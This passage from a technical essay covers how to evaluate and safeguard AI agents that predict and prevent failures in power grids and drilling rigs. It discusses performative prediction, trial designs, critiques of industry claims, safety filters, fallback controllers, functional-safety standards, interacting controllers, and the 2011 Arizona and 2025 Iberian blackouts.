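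Liley and colleagues show that repeated retraining can cause this kind of swing even when every model fits its data perfectly. The scores can also settle, but that may not be much better. If the agent scales its action to the score, using full strength at 40% and half strength at 20%, the scores converge on about 22%, and about 22 of the 100 transformers fail each year. The model is accurate because it predicts the result of its own use, but acting at full strength would have kept failures to eight.

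Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it made reliable economic forecasts impossible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions affect events, but finds that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. The 22% score is an example of an accurate but undesirable prediction.

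Hospitals face the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with severe infections. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore show the lowest accuracy. A utility that judged its agent by how many warnings came true could switch off one that was working well.

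Acting on a prediction can also cause the predicted failure. In another of their examples, a model gives a patient a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves a scarce life-support machine for patients with at least 10%. The patient dies without it, and the next version of the model learns that such patients never survive. Similarly, if a rig crew responds to a false stuck-pipe alarm by stopping the pumps and the pipe, cuttings may settle and trap the pipe, making the false alarm look correct.

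The easiest precaution is to record every action alongside the measurements, so that engineers can separate the cases in which the agent intervened. These cases resemble censored records, in which observation ends before the machine fails. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) warns that treating such records as failures, or discarding them, biases maintenance forecasts. Labelling them as healthy would also be wrong. The usual statistical corrections assume that observation ended for reasons unrelated to the risk of failure, but an agent intervenes because that risk looks high.

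Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict what will happen under a particular treatment. A grid or drilling agent using this approach would make two forecasts, one with the action and one without. The difference between them is the benefit of acting, but estimating it requires evidence about cases where nobody acted.

### Ways to estimate what would have happened

Silent running is the safest way to start. The agent records its forecasts and what it would have done, but the crew or control room doesn't see these records and works as before. This measures lead times, missed failures and the share of warnings that were right. The baseline is fair because operators already prevent some failures themselves. But silent running can't show whether the agent's action would have worked, and withholding a forecast of a blowout would be unethical. The operator therefore has to set a level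 of danger above which the crew gets the warning, which removes the most serious cases from the test.

In a simulation replay, engineers feed the recorded conditions into a model of the equipment, leave out the agent's action, and see whether the simulated equipment fails. The result can be strong evidence that the agent kept a power line from overheating, because the current and the weather largely determine the line's temperature. It is weaker evidence for stuck pipe, because nobody has measured the bed of cuttings around the drill string. Before relying on a replay, engineers should test the simulator on past cases in which nobody acted. If it predicts failures that didn't happen, it will also make the agent appear to have averted more failures than it did.

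Comparing similar wells or feeders is inexpensive because operators already have the records, but the comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent halves the failure rate of every transformer it acts on, from 10% to 5% for old units and from 1% to 0.5% for new ones. It acts on 900 old and 100 new transformers, and leaves 100 old and 900 new ones alone. About 46 of the transformers it acted on fail, compared with 19 of those it left alone, so the agent seems to have more than doubled the risk.

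Comparing old units with old and new with new removes this error, but engineers can adjust only for differences that someone recorded. Vanderschueren and colleagues, who studied more than 4,000 maintenance contracts, list the assumptions that such adjustments require. One is that no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, though a driller's skill could easily affect both. Another is that every kind of machine had some chance of receiving each treatment. An agent with a fixed threshold violates this second assumption because it always acts above the threshold, which leaves no untreated cases at the same level of risk.

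A staggered roll-out can avoid both problems. The operator draws lots to decide the order in which areas get the agent, then compares areas that have it with areas still waiting. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which chance decides which hospitals or units use a model. Making some areas wait is easier to justify if the operator can't install the agent everywhere at once and every area will eventually get it. The order has to be random, though. RTE installed its zonal controllers in stages, but if it started with the most congested areas, as would be sensible, the early and late areas differed from the outset.

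On a grid, the areas must also be large enough to contain the agent's side effects. If the agent moves load from its own feeder to one that doesn't have the agent yet, the second feeder may fail more often, which makes the agent look more effective than it is.

Such trials are slow because failures are rare. With 500 transformers in each group and a monthly failure rate of 0.5%, about 30 in each group would fail in a year without the agent. If the agent halved that number, the expected gap between the groups would be 15 failures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. If the agent prevented only a quarter of failures, the gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. Blowouts are far too rare for a single operator to test this way. Balcarcel and colleagues add that clinical trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

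The last method deliberately creates untreated cases by varying the action threshold at random. In the earlier example, disconnecting a transformer broke even at a 25% risk of failure. An agent could draw its threshold from between 20% and 30% each time, so whether it disconnected a transformer with a risk near 25% would be random. With 50 transformers in each group, about 12 or 13 would fail without the action and two or three with it, a clear difference. The utility would expect no net loss, because the ten extra failures would cost about as much as the 50 disconnections it avoided. But the extra failures would cut off customers' power, and a failing transformer can catch fire.

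Random variation is therefore defensible only where a wrong choice does little harm and operators can reverse it. It would be indefensible to randomize whether to shut in a well during a kick. When the stakes are low, the test can also be slow because few failures occur. At the 0.5% risk where a load reduction breaks even, 1,000 cases in each group would produce about five failures without the action and one with it. Liley and colleagues suggest a blunter version, in which the model calculates no scores for a randomly chosen group, and acknowledge the ethical problem that this group loses any benefit from the model.

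Remedies for stick-slip are much easier to test because stick-slip responds within seconds and crews can switch the remedy on and off. Shell switched its system on and off within the same well in Mobile Bay to compare it with ordinary drilling. Choosing the on and off periods at random would have made the comparison stronger, since nobody could then have favoured the system by switching it on in easier rock.

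### Tracing published claims

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) states that AI-based fault detection can shorten power cuts by 30–50%. It cites no study for the figure, which appears in its summary and in a table of potential applications. The only example there is an unnamed operator that locates a fault to within 100 metres and sends a repair crew, so the claim is about repairing faults faster, not preventing them. The agency also surveyed grid operators from 13 countries and found that only 23% used AI in real-time operations.

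JPT's *The Evolution of AI and Machine Learning* later reported that such systems "were shown to" achieve the reduction, which makes an unsourced estimate sound like an experimental result. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* is more cautious and describes reliability gains as hard to quantify beyond individual case studies.

In *Agentic AI in power plants*, an article for the software supplier iFactory, Quinn (2026) cites an 11% reduction in outages in "European grid trials" and 70% fewer unexpected breakdowns. Quinn names no operator, country or study for either figure, so neither can be checked. Utility executives in IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* report an 11% boost in grid uptime, but nothing shows that Quinn's 11% figure came from there. Taken literally, an 11% increase in uptime is impossible for most grids, because a customer who loses power for two hours a year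 already has it 99.98% of the time.

Other claims measure activity rather than averted failures. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, describes an advisory agent that raised the share of interventions made proactively from about 20% to 65%, but acting on false warnings would also raise that share.

*Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study* (Glass, Melin and colleagues, 2015) is the original study behind a claim from Chattanooga, Tennessee. It reports that annual outage minutes fell by 43.5% after the city's utility, EPB, installed about 1,200 automatic switches. When a fault occurs, the switches isolate the damaged section and reroute power around it, usually within one or two seconds. They do not predict or prevent the fault, but customers beyond it avoid a long outage.

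The size of the improvement depends on the dates compared. According to the study, the average customer lost power for 112 minutes a year before the project and 61.8 minutes by early 2015, excluding major storms. This is a 45% fall, the figure given in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015). In its annual report, EPB (2013) claimed a 60% reduction for that year. All three are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so they include the effects of anything else that changed, such as tree trimming or the weather. EPB brought the switches into service over about a year, so it could have compared early circuits with later ones, but the study reports results only for the whole system.

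Glass and colleagues also estimated that, without the switches, 72,622 customers would have lost power in a storm on 5 July 2012, whereas 32,043 had a sustained outage. The difference of 40,579 is fairly convincing because engineers knew where the faults were, and before the project a fault cut off everyone on the circuit.

The length of the avoided outages is much less certain. The study assumes that ten crews working on 56 circuits would have needed 16.8 hours to restore power by hand. For 40,579 customers, that would be about 41 million customer-minutes, but the study reports a saving of only 4.9 million, or about two hours per customer. It does not explain the difference, which makes its estimate of $23.2 million in avoided costs hard to rely on.

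In the study, the average interruption in ordinary conditions lengthened from 79 minutes to just over 89, even though customers had about half as many interruptions. The switches had probably removed many of the easier cases from the record, which would raise the average even if repair crews were no slower. A program trained only on the later data could wrongly learn that faults in Chattanooga had become harder to fix.

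## Safe limits, safe states and fallback

A safe operating envelope is the set of conditions and settings within which equipment may run. Some limits are fixed, such as a voltage range, and others change with the state of the equipment. In the drilling software of Cayeux and colleagues, the highest safe pump rate depends on the movement and rotation of the drill string, the depth of the bit, the temperature and the load of cuttings in the mud. The limit on pipe speed depends on flow and rotation while the mud circulates, and on how long the mud has been gelling after circulation stops. The software also limits how quickly the pumps may speed up or slow down, since a sharp change can fracture the rock or let fluid into the well.

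A safe state is a condition that software or a crew can bring the process to and hold it in without serious harm. A process can be inside its envelope without being in a safe state. For example, a power line at 50 °C and warming quickly is within its limit but may not stay there. An agent needs an envelope for its ordinary actions and a safe state to fall back on when those actions fail.

### Clipping, simulating and filtering

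Clipping replaces any request beyond a limit with the limit. It is fast and easy to check, but limits set one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the pressure in a well can rise by 30 bar before the rock fractures. Pumping at full rate adds 20 bar, and lowering the pipe at full speed adds 15. Either is safe alone, but together they add 35 bar, enough to fracture the rock. The drilling software reduces this problem by recalculating the pump limit as the pipe's speed changes.

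Simulating an action first can catch such combinations, because the simulator predicts their joint effect. The software then rejects any action that would break a limit, such as the line opening that overloaded line C in the earlier grid example. The check has to cover the whole change, not only its end point. A pump rate may be safe once the mud is flowing but fracture the rock during the restart, while the gelled mud still resists flow. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, make the same point about generative AI, arguing that a model that strays outside the limits and corrects itself afterwards is hard to certify. They therefore treat its output as a proposal that separate decision rules must govern. After rejecting a proposal, the software still needs a better one, and a rule for what to do if every proposal fails.

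A safety filter makes the smallest change to the agent's request that keeps the process safe. One common form is:

minimise (u − u_a)², subject to h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x)

Here u_a is the setting the agent requests and u is the setting the filter sends. The barrier function h measures the remaining margin in the present state x and in the state x′ that the filter's model forecasts for the next step. The process may use up at most a fraction γ of its present margin in one step, where γ is between 0 and 1.

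In this example, the limit of 55.7 °C is the French line's, and the other figures are invented. The conductor is at 53.7 °C, 2 °C below the limit. With γ at 0.25, the line may warm by at most a quarter of that margin, or 0.5 °C, in the next minute. Heating and cooling balance at a flow of 50 megawatts, and each megawatt above that warms the line by 0.1 °C a minute. The agent requests 60 megawatts, which would warm the line by 1 °C, so the filter reduces the request to 55 megawatts. The filter would have passed a request for 53 megawatts unchanged.

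A minute later the margin is 1.5 °C, so the filter allows 0.375 °C of warming, or 53.75 megawatts. If the agent keeps requesting more flow, the margin shrinks by a quarter each minute but never reaches zero. Clipping the flow at 50 megawatts would also protect the line, but it would waste capacity whenever the line was cool.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It uses the term "safety cage" for software that confines an AI system to safe limits. According to the report, if the limits are too simple, the AI system ends up imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. The report also says that barrier functions tend to be conservative and do not actively steer a process back from the limit. Engineers can therefore use them to trigger a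 switch to a different controller.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers call this kind of switching run-time assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the process while a monitor checks it. If the process gets too close to a limit, the monitor passes control to a simple controller that engineers have already verified. The safety proof then has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, which is much less work than proving that the complex controller always behaves well.

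The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose the monitor checks a line every 15 seconds and the simple controller relies on curtailment, which takes 45 seconds to work, so up to a minute can pass before the flow falls. If the line can warm by 1 °C a minute, the monitor has to switch with at least 1 °C of margin left. The monitor also needs a stricter condition for switching back than for switching to the simple controller, or control may flip back and forth at the boundary.

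A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data, outputs outside an expected range, or signs of uncertainty inside the model. According to TR 5469, relying on uncertainty is risky because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The monitor may also use machine learning, but if it learned from the same data as the agent, both may miss the same danger.

CISA recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example if an AI system's outputs fall below a required performance or safety standard. It also advises them to plan how to bypass or replace the system, because adding AI creates new ways for the whole installation to fail.

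### Separate safety systems

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The ordinary control system keeps the process running, and the safety system acts when ordinary control isn't enough. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that a single broken sensor, software error or bad command can't disable both. Protective relays on a grid and the blowout preventer on a rig have a similar role.

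An agent that changes setpoints should be part of the control system, separate from the safety system. If it could also raise the safety system's trip limits or switch off alarms, one bad forecast could lead it to make a harmful change and disable the protection against that change. CISA lists the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks of using AI in operational technology.

An agent that is fully separate from the safety system still affects how often that system has to work. If the safety system fails one time in 100 and the process needs it once every ten years, the expected accident rate is one in 1,000 years. An agent that runs the equipment closer to its limits, so that the process needs the safety system once a year, raises the rate to one in 100 years. A good agent could lower the rate by making the process need the safety system less often.

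### What the standards say about machine learning

The basic international standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, and its current edition dates from 2010. When TR 5469 came out in January 2024, it found that mature safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The report classifies AI by its role:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety system, able to make its decisions | A network that decides when to seal a well |
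| A2 | Inside a safety system, but not making its decisions | Software that diagnoses a faulty safety sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers to develop a safety system | A program that helps to design a relay's logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An agent that changes how often a safety system must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Isolated software that only writes reports |

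It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as further testing and monitoring. For class III, the report found no known methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently at any level from A to C. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. At levels A to C, the scheme assumes that the AI finished learning before it entered service, so an agent that keeps retraining itself on live data would fit only level D.

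Most predictive remediation agents would be at level C, provided a separate safety system backs them up. If a utility removed a relay or relaxed a trip limit because its agent had been preventing overloads, it would be relying on the agent as a safety function and should assess it at level A, even if the software had not changed.

TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, still lists the original, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current. Its successor will be ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the requirements, lists within their scope the use of non-AI safety functions to guard an AI system, as in run-time assurance. The comment period for a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's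 *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. A month later, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, by Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial control, still listed all three parts as in progress.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly ready. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and covers class II only in combination with TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's 2026 entry under the same title, which still listed the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 comes out after the new edition, class II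 developers will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

Belliardi, giving a personal view, argues that the usual approach is hard to apply to learned systems because their outputs can change even when the inputs do not, which makes risk hard to quantify and incidents hard to reproduce. This fairly describes many language models, but it fits a fixed neural network less well. TR 5469 points out that many trained systems are deterministic when in use. The harder problem with a fixed network is that engineers can't test every input.

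Testing alone is a slow way to establish reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a safety function fails less than once in 100 demands, engineers would need 299 tests in a row without a failure. The result would hold only if the tests resembled real demands, and kicks and grid faults are varied and rare.

### Does staying within limits make an agent safe?

It is tempting to conclude that an agent confined to safe limits must be safe. The argument has four premises:

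1. The limits are in the right place.
2. The measurements show the true state of the process.
3. The model that checks the agent's actions covers the situation.
4. At least one safe action is always available.

If all four are true, the agent cannot cause the harms the limits are meant to prevent, but in practice any of them can fail.

Limits often rest on estimates. Suppose engineers estimate that a rock formation will fracture at 300 bar, and their error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 bar. A limit of 300 bar has a 50% chance of being too high. Lowering it to 290 bar reduces that chance to about 2%, but leaves a narrower range of pressures for drilling. Limits can also omit a hazard. The software of Cayeux and colleagues does not yet deal with vibration, so a combination of weight on the bit and rotation speed could pass every check and still cause stick-slip. Several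 controllers can also cause harm together while each stays within its own limits.

Even when a filter works as designed, measurement errors can lead it to allow unsafe actions. If the temperature sensor in the line example reads 1 °C low, the true margin at the start is 1 °C, but the filter calculates 2 °C. It allows the same warming as before, and the line passes its true limit in the third minute while the filter still shows a margin of more than 0.8 °C. Engineers can subtract the largest plausible sensor error from the margin, but this reduces the line's usable capacity. On a rig, the possible error is much larger. For example, nobody knows the size or density of each rock cutting, though both affect the pressure in the well.

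A model can also be wrong about conditions it wasn't built for. Suppose the wind drops and the flow at which the line's heating and cooling balance falls from 50 megawatts to 40, but the filter's model still uses 50. The filter allows 55 megawatts because its model predicts 0.5 °C of warming, but the line warms by 1.5 °C and passes its limit a minute later. The error margin in the simulation by Straub and colleagues was too small in a similar way. Learned models also have gaps in their training data. According to TR 5469, simple bounds on each input are unlikely to reveal these gaps, because every reading can be normal on its own while the combination is new.

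The assumption that a safe action always exists is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the filter allows for a forecast error of 0.3 °C a minute, and the agent can't reduce the flow below 49 megawatts. If the full error occurs every minute, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 °C after four minutes. The filter's rule then requires a flow of about 48.6 megawatts, which is below the agent's minimum, so no permitted setting is left even though the line is still within its limit.

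To avoid this trap, engineers work backwards from what the equipment can do to find the states from which a safe action will always be available. This example has no such states, because even at 49 megawatts the line could warm by 0.2 °C a minute. The operator would need more curtailment or a battery before letting the agent run.

Some wells have no safe setting either. Suppose fluid enters the well below 290 bar, the rock fractures at 300 bar, and circulating the mud adds 12 bar. Mud heavy enough to hold 290 bar with the pumps off produces 302 bar with them on. No mud weight is safe in both conditions, and software that controlled only the pumps could not solve the problem. Managed pressure drilling can solve it by using lighter mud and adding back-pressure whenever the pumps stop.

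### When stopping is dangerous

For many machines the safe state is off, and TR 5469 gives switching off the power as one example of a fallback. But a state that is safe against one hazard may be dangerous with respect to another. The definition of a safety function that TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508 refers to a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event".

A grid's safe state has to be one in which most customers stay connected and the network can survive the loss of another component. Switching off the whole grid would cause the blackout the agent was meant to prevent, and restarting could take hours or days because many power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators can disconnect one district to save the rest. This limits the harm, but people in that district still lose power.

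On a rig, stopping the pumps and the pipe after a stuck-pipe warning can cause the sticking it was meant to prevent. Stopping the pumps also removes the extra pressure that circulation creates, so fluid may enter the well. During a kick, however, the correct sequence includes stopping the pumps and the rotation, because the crew is about to seal the well. The software therefore has to identify the hazard, at least roughly, before it can choose a safe state.

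Safe states can also be temporary. The safe modes of Cayeux and colleagues are meant to avoid making conditions worse immediately and to keep the process safe "for a certain amount of time" while the driller takes over. One module tracks what the rig is doing, and another chooses a response to suit that activity if equipment fails or a recovery procedure does not work. A broken communication link or a hardware fault can trigger the switch to safe mode. Cayeux and colleagues assign the safe-mode response to the rig's own control system so that it can react quickly when the link to other software fails.

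### Hold, revert or hand over

An agent that fails, or loses its data, has three main fallbacks.

| Fallback | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | The process changes slowly and the fault is brief | Conditions change while the setting does not |
| Revert to fixed automation | Engineers have tested simple rules for the situation | The agent has left the equipment in a state the rules don't cover |
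| Hand over to a person | The process will stay stable long enough | The person knows too little about what has happened |

Holding the last setting avoids a sudden change and needs no new decision. It suits a transformer's tap changer, which can usually stay where it is for several minutes, but it suits a warming line much less well. In the earlier example, holding the flow at 55 megawatts uses up the 2 °C margin in four minutes. Even a helpful setting can sometimes be held only for a limited time. A battery that is absorbing 15 megawatts and has room for 30 megawatt-hours will be full in two hours, and the line then has to carry that power again.

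Fixed automation, used as a fallback, keeps responding to new measurements. For a congested area, it could be as crude as the old French practice of curtailing half of the local renewable output. But its rules have to match the state in which the agent leaves the grid. If the agent has split several substations into an arrangement that the designers of the rules never studied, a response that relieved the original network might overload the new one. An operator can prevent this by restricting the agent to arrangements in which engineers have tested the fallback, although the agent then loses some flexibility.

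A person can recognise problems that neither the agent nor the fixed rules cover. But Cayeux and colleagues expect drillers to have very little awareness of the situation while the software is in control, so handing control to a person is useful only if that person can catch up in time.

The fallbacks can also work in sequence. A controller might hold its setting for a few seconds in case a lost signal returns, then revert to fixed rules while alerting an operator. Dai and colleagues propose that designers tie each safety requirement to a signal the system can measure, an action chosen in advance, and a named owner who takes on the problem next. Without a named owner, a fallback may keep a process stable for hours while everyone assumes someone else is fixing the agent.

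### Deepwater Horizon's automatic function

A fallback may sit idle for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until it is needed. The Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, shows the danger. The rig's blowout preventer had an automatic function, often called a deadman, for when the rig lost its power, hydraulic and communication connections to the preventer. The deadman was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could trigger it.

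In 2014 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported wiring faults in both of the preventer's pods. The fault in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod. The fault in the yellow pod would have made two coils in a critical valve work against each other, but a battery failure happened to disable one coil, so the other could operate the valve alone. The Board concluded that the blades probably did close on the night of the accident.

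The blades did not seal the well. According to the Board, a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the drill pipe had buckled it and pushed it off centre. The blades punctured the pipe without cutting cleanly through it, and more oil and gas escaped. The Board warned that pipe can buckle this way even when a crew appears to have shut in a well successfully, and that the crew would be unlikely to notice. Even with correct wiring, the ram could not have reliably cut pipe in that position.

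Regular testing can find wiring faults and flat batteries. Suppose each pod develops a hidden fault about once every ten years. If a pod is fully tested and repaired every year, the chance that it is out of order when the crew needs it is about 5% on average. With a test and repair every five years, the chance is about 21%. If faults in the two pods are independent, the chance that both are out of order is about 0.3% with yearly tests and 6% with tests every five years.

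Faults in identical equipment are often not independent, since the same technician or wrong diagram may affect both pods. If one fault in ten disables both at once, the yearly-test figure rises from 0.3% to about 0.75%. Adding a third identical pod would barely help, but using a different design for the second pod, or having a different team maintain it, would reduce this shared risk.

The backup controller for a grid or drilling agent needs to be tested. Operators can take the agent out of service at a quiet time and let the backup run the real equipment. This test would expose a dead battery or a broken link, but it would not reproduce emergency conditions, so it would miss faults like the buckled pipe on Deepwater Horizon.

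## Interacting controllers and false data

An agent can follow all its rules and still cause harm if other controllers respond to its actions or if its measurements are false. Checking the agent's commands may not reveal either problem, because each command can look reasonable given the agent's measurements.

### Two agents and two lines

Suppose two parallel power lines, A and B, each have a limit of 96 megawatts. Line A carries 98 and line B carries 92. Moving 3 megawatts from A to B would put both at 95, within their limits. But each line has its own agent, which measures only that line. To leave a margin for error, each agent aims for 90 megawatts and pushes any excess onto the other line.

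Both agents act at the same moment, once a minute. Agent A moves 8 megawatts from line A to line B while agent B moves 2 the other way, a net shift of 6 that leaves line A carrying 92 and line B carrying 98. A minute later the shift reverses and the overload returns to line A, although each agent's log records a correct response to a real overload.

An error in the agents' models can make the swing larger. If each megawatt they order actually shifts 1.2 megawatts, the swing grows until each line in turn carries about 102.5 megawatts. Having the agents act one at a time doesn't help either, because their targets add up to 180 megawatts and the lines have to carry 190, so both targets can never be met. Agent A would bring its line down to 90 megawatts and raise B's line to 100, and agent B would then send 10 megawatts back.

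The swing stops if each agent removes only half of its excess at a time. Agent A then shifts 4 megawatts to the other line and agent B shifts 1, which puts both lines at 95. After that, each agent shifts 2.5 megawatts a minute to the other line, and the two transfers cancel out. But if the operator adds a second agent with the same rule to each line, the original oscillation returns. A safe step size therefore depends on the number of other controllers, which an agent can't determine from its own line's readings. A single controller for both lines would avoid the problem.

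Two programs on a drilling rig can also correct the same error twice. If the pressure in a well is 8 bar too high, one program may slow the pumps to lower it by 8 bar while another opens the back-pressure valve to do the same. The pressure then ends up 8 bar too low, and fluid may enter the well.

### Coupling through voltage and frequency

Controllers can also affect each other when they are far apart, because equipment across a grid responds to the same voltage and frequency. Tap changers are a well-known example. When a transmission line fails, voltages drop and customers' equipment tends to draw less power, which relieves the remaining lines. The tap changers then restore the customers' voltage, as they should. Consumption recovers, the transmission voltage falls further, and the tap changers move again. *Emergency Control of Transmission Voltages by Coordinating DERs From Multiple Substations*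 (2026) describes how this loop makes the voltage unstable in a test grid. It also warns that controlling batteries and solar panels separately at each substation could help trigger the instability.

Solar inverters can interact in a similar way. In *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments* (2026), Krishnan, Aftab and colleagues simulate groups of inverters that use different rules on one local network, and warn that uncoordinated rules can worsen voltage control and stability. Even controllers of a single type can make voltages oscillate if their control of reactive power is poorly designed, according to *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025).

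The evidence for coupling through frequency comes from real grids. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) traced a pattern in grid frequency to the software that manages large batteries. The pattern has grown substantially in the Nordic and British grids. They consider the pattern a potential burden on future grids, although changes to the battery software could reduce it.

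### Agents that share a mistake

Agents that never respond to each other can still fail together if they use the same model. Suppose 50 areas each have an agent that can curtail 40 megawatts, and each agent wrongly does so 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, an average of one agent is wrong at any moment, and five or more are wrong together only about 0.3% of the time. If all 50 errors come from the same flaw, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts at once 2% of the time. The average loss is the same in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal the difference.

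*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, December 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, considers what could happen if AI agents worked at every level of a power grid. Most of the grid risks it describes concern energy markets. In one scenario, trading programs buy because of a favourable forecast of renewable output, other programs buy because the price is rising, and news coverage attracts still more buyers. The trigger is not very convincing, because a forecast of plentiful wind would normally lower the price. In another scenario, pricing programs learn to match each other's price increases without any agreement between their owners.

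The study describes itself as exploratory and scenario-based, and it doesn't test agents on a grid. It cites evidence of herding in energy markets during past crises, and a simulation in which AI-driven charging companies showed moderate collusion. These findings make the market scenarios more plausible, but they are not evidence about agents that control lines or transformers. Official investigations of blackouts are more useful for understanding those agents, even though the controllers involved were much simpler.

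### The 2011 Arizona–Southern California blackout

On 8 September 2011, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, California and Mexico lost power within 11 minutes. An inquiry by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC (2012) found that the blackout began with the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line. A grid with N-1 security should survive that, and this line had tripped two months earlier without causing a blackout.

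Losing the line pushed power onto other routes, including five lines that entered San Diego from the north. An automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant would cut this path if the current on it stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | What operated | Current on the northern path afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Relays disconnect the 500-kilovolt line after a fault | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Overload relays disconnect two transformers at Coachella Valley | 6,600 amps |
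| 15:32:10 | A relay disconnects the Ramon transformer, and low-voltage protection starts cutting off customers | Up to 7,800 amps, then about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Overload protection disconnects six more transformers | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | A relay opens the El Centro–Pilot Knob line | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme disconnects 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
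| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opens the S Line itself | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts the northern path | Path disconnected |

The S Line remedial action scheme was meant to protect a transformer at El Centro from overload. According to FERC and NERC, it "operated as designed", but the transformer was carrying only 38% of its normal rating. The scheme disconnected generation that San Diego needed, so the city drew more power from the north and pushed the path further above its threshold.

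The investigators simulated the scheme opening the S Line without first disconnecting the generators. The current would have settled at about 7,730 amps, and San Diego would probably have kept its power, although the neighbouring Imperial Irrigation District would still have lost its own. If the scheme had done nothing, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amps. Opening the line would therefore have helped, and the harm came from disconnecting the generators first.

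The San Onofre scheme had never operated before, and nobody had studied its effect on neighbouring networks. It left San Diego and the areas still connected to it with too little generation. Automatic load shedding then began cutting off customers to restore the balance. In the Mexican part, it removed 512 megawatts of demand, but generators producing about 590 megawatts also tripped, which more than cancelled the benefit. The whole area had lost power by 15:38:38.

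A relay setting that protects one transformer well can be worse for the grid around it. Engineers had meant the Ramon transformer to disconnect at 120% of its rating, but its relay was mistakenly set to 207%. The mistake slowed the cascade, because the transformer would have tripped about four minutes earlier at the intended setting.

### The 2025 Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage, not an overload. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, attributes it to a combination of factors. Reactive power was central. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, which raises the voltage, and generators or shunt reactors (large coils) have to absorb it.

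According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report, two sets of oscillations disturbed the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines. This damped the oscillations, but each line then carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and operators, who switched reactors by hand, could not connect the rest in time.

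Spain's wind and solar farms worsened the voltage rise. The rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a solar farm absorbs about 0.2 megavars, the unit of reactive power, for every megawatt it produces. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts shortly before the collapse. At that power factor, they would have absorbed about 100 megavars less when the grid needed them to absorb more.

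The high voltage then set off a cascade of automatic disconnections. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, removing 355 megawatts. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the protection responded to high voltage on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side, although the 400-kilovolt side was within its normal range at 417.9 kilovolts. Plants near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, removing another 727 megawatts, and 928 megawatts more followed within two seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped.

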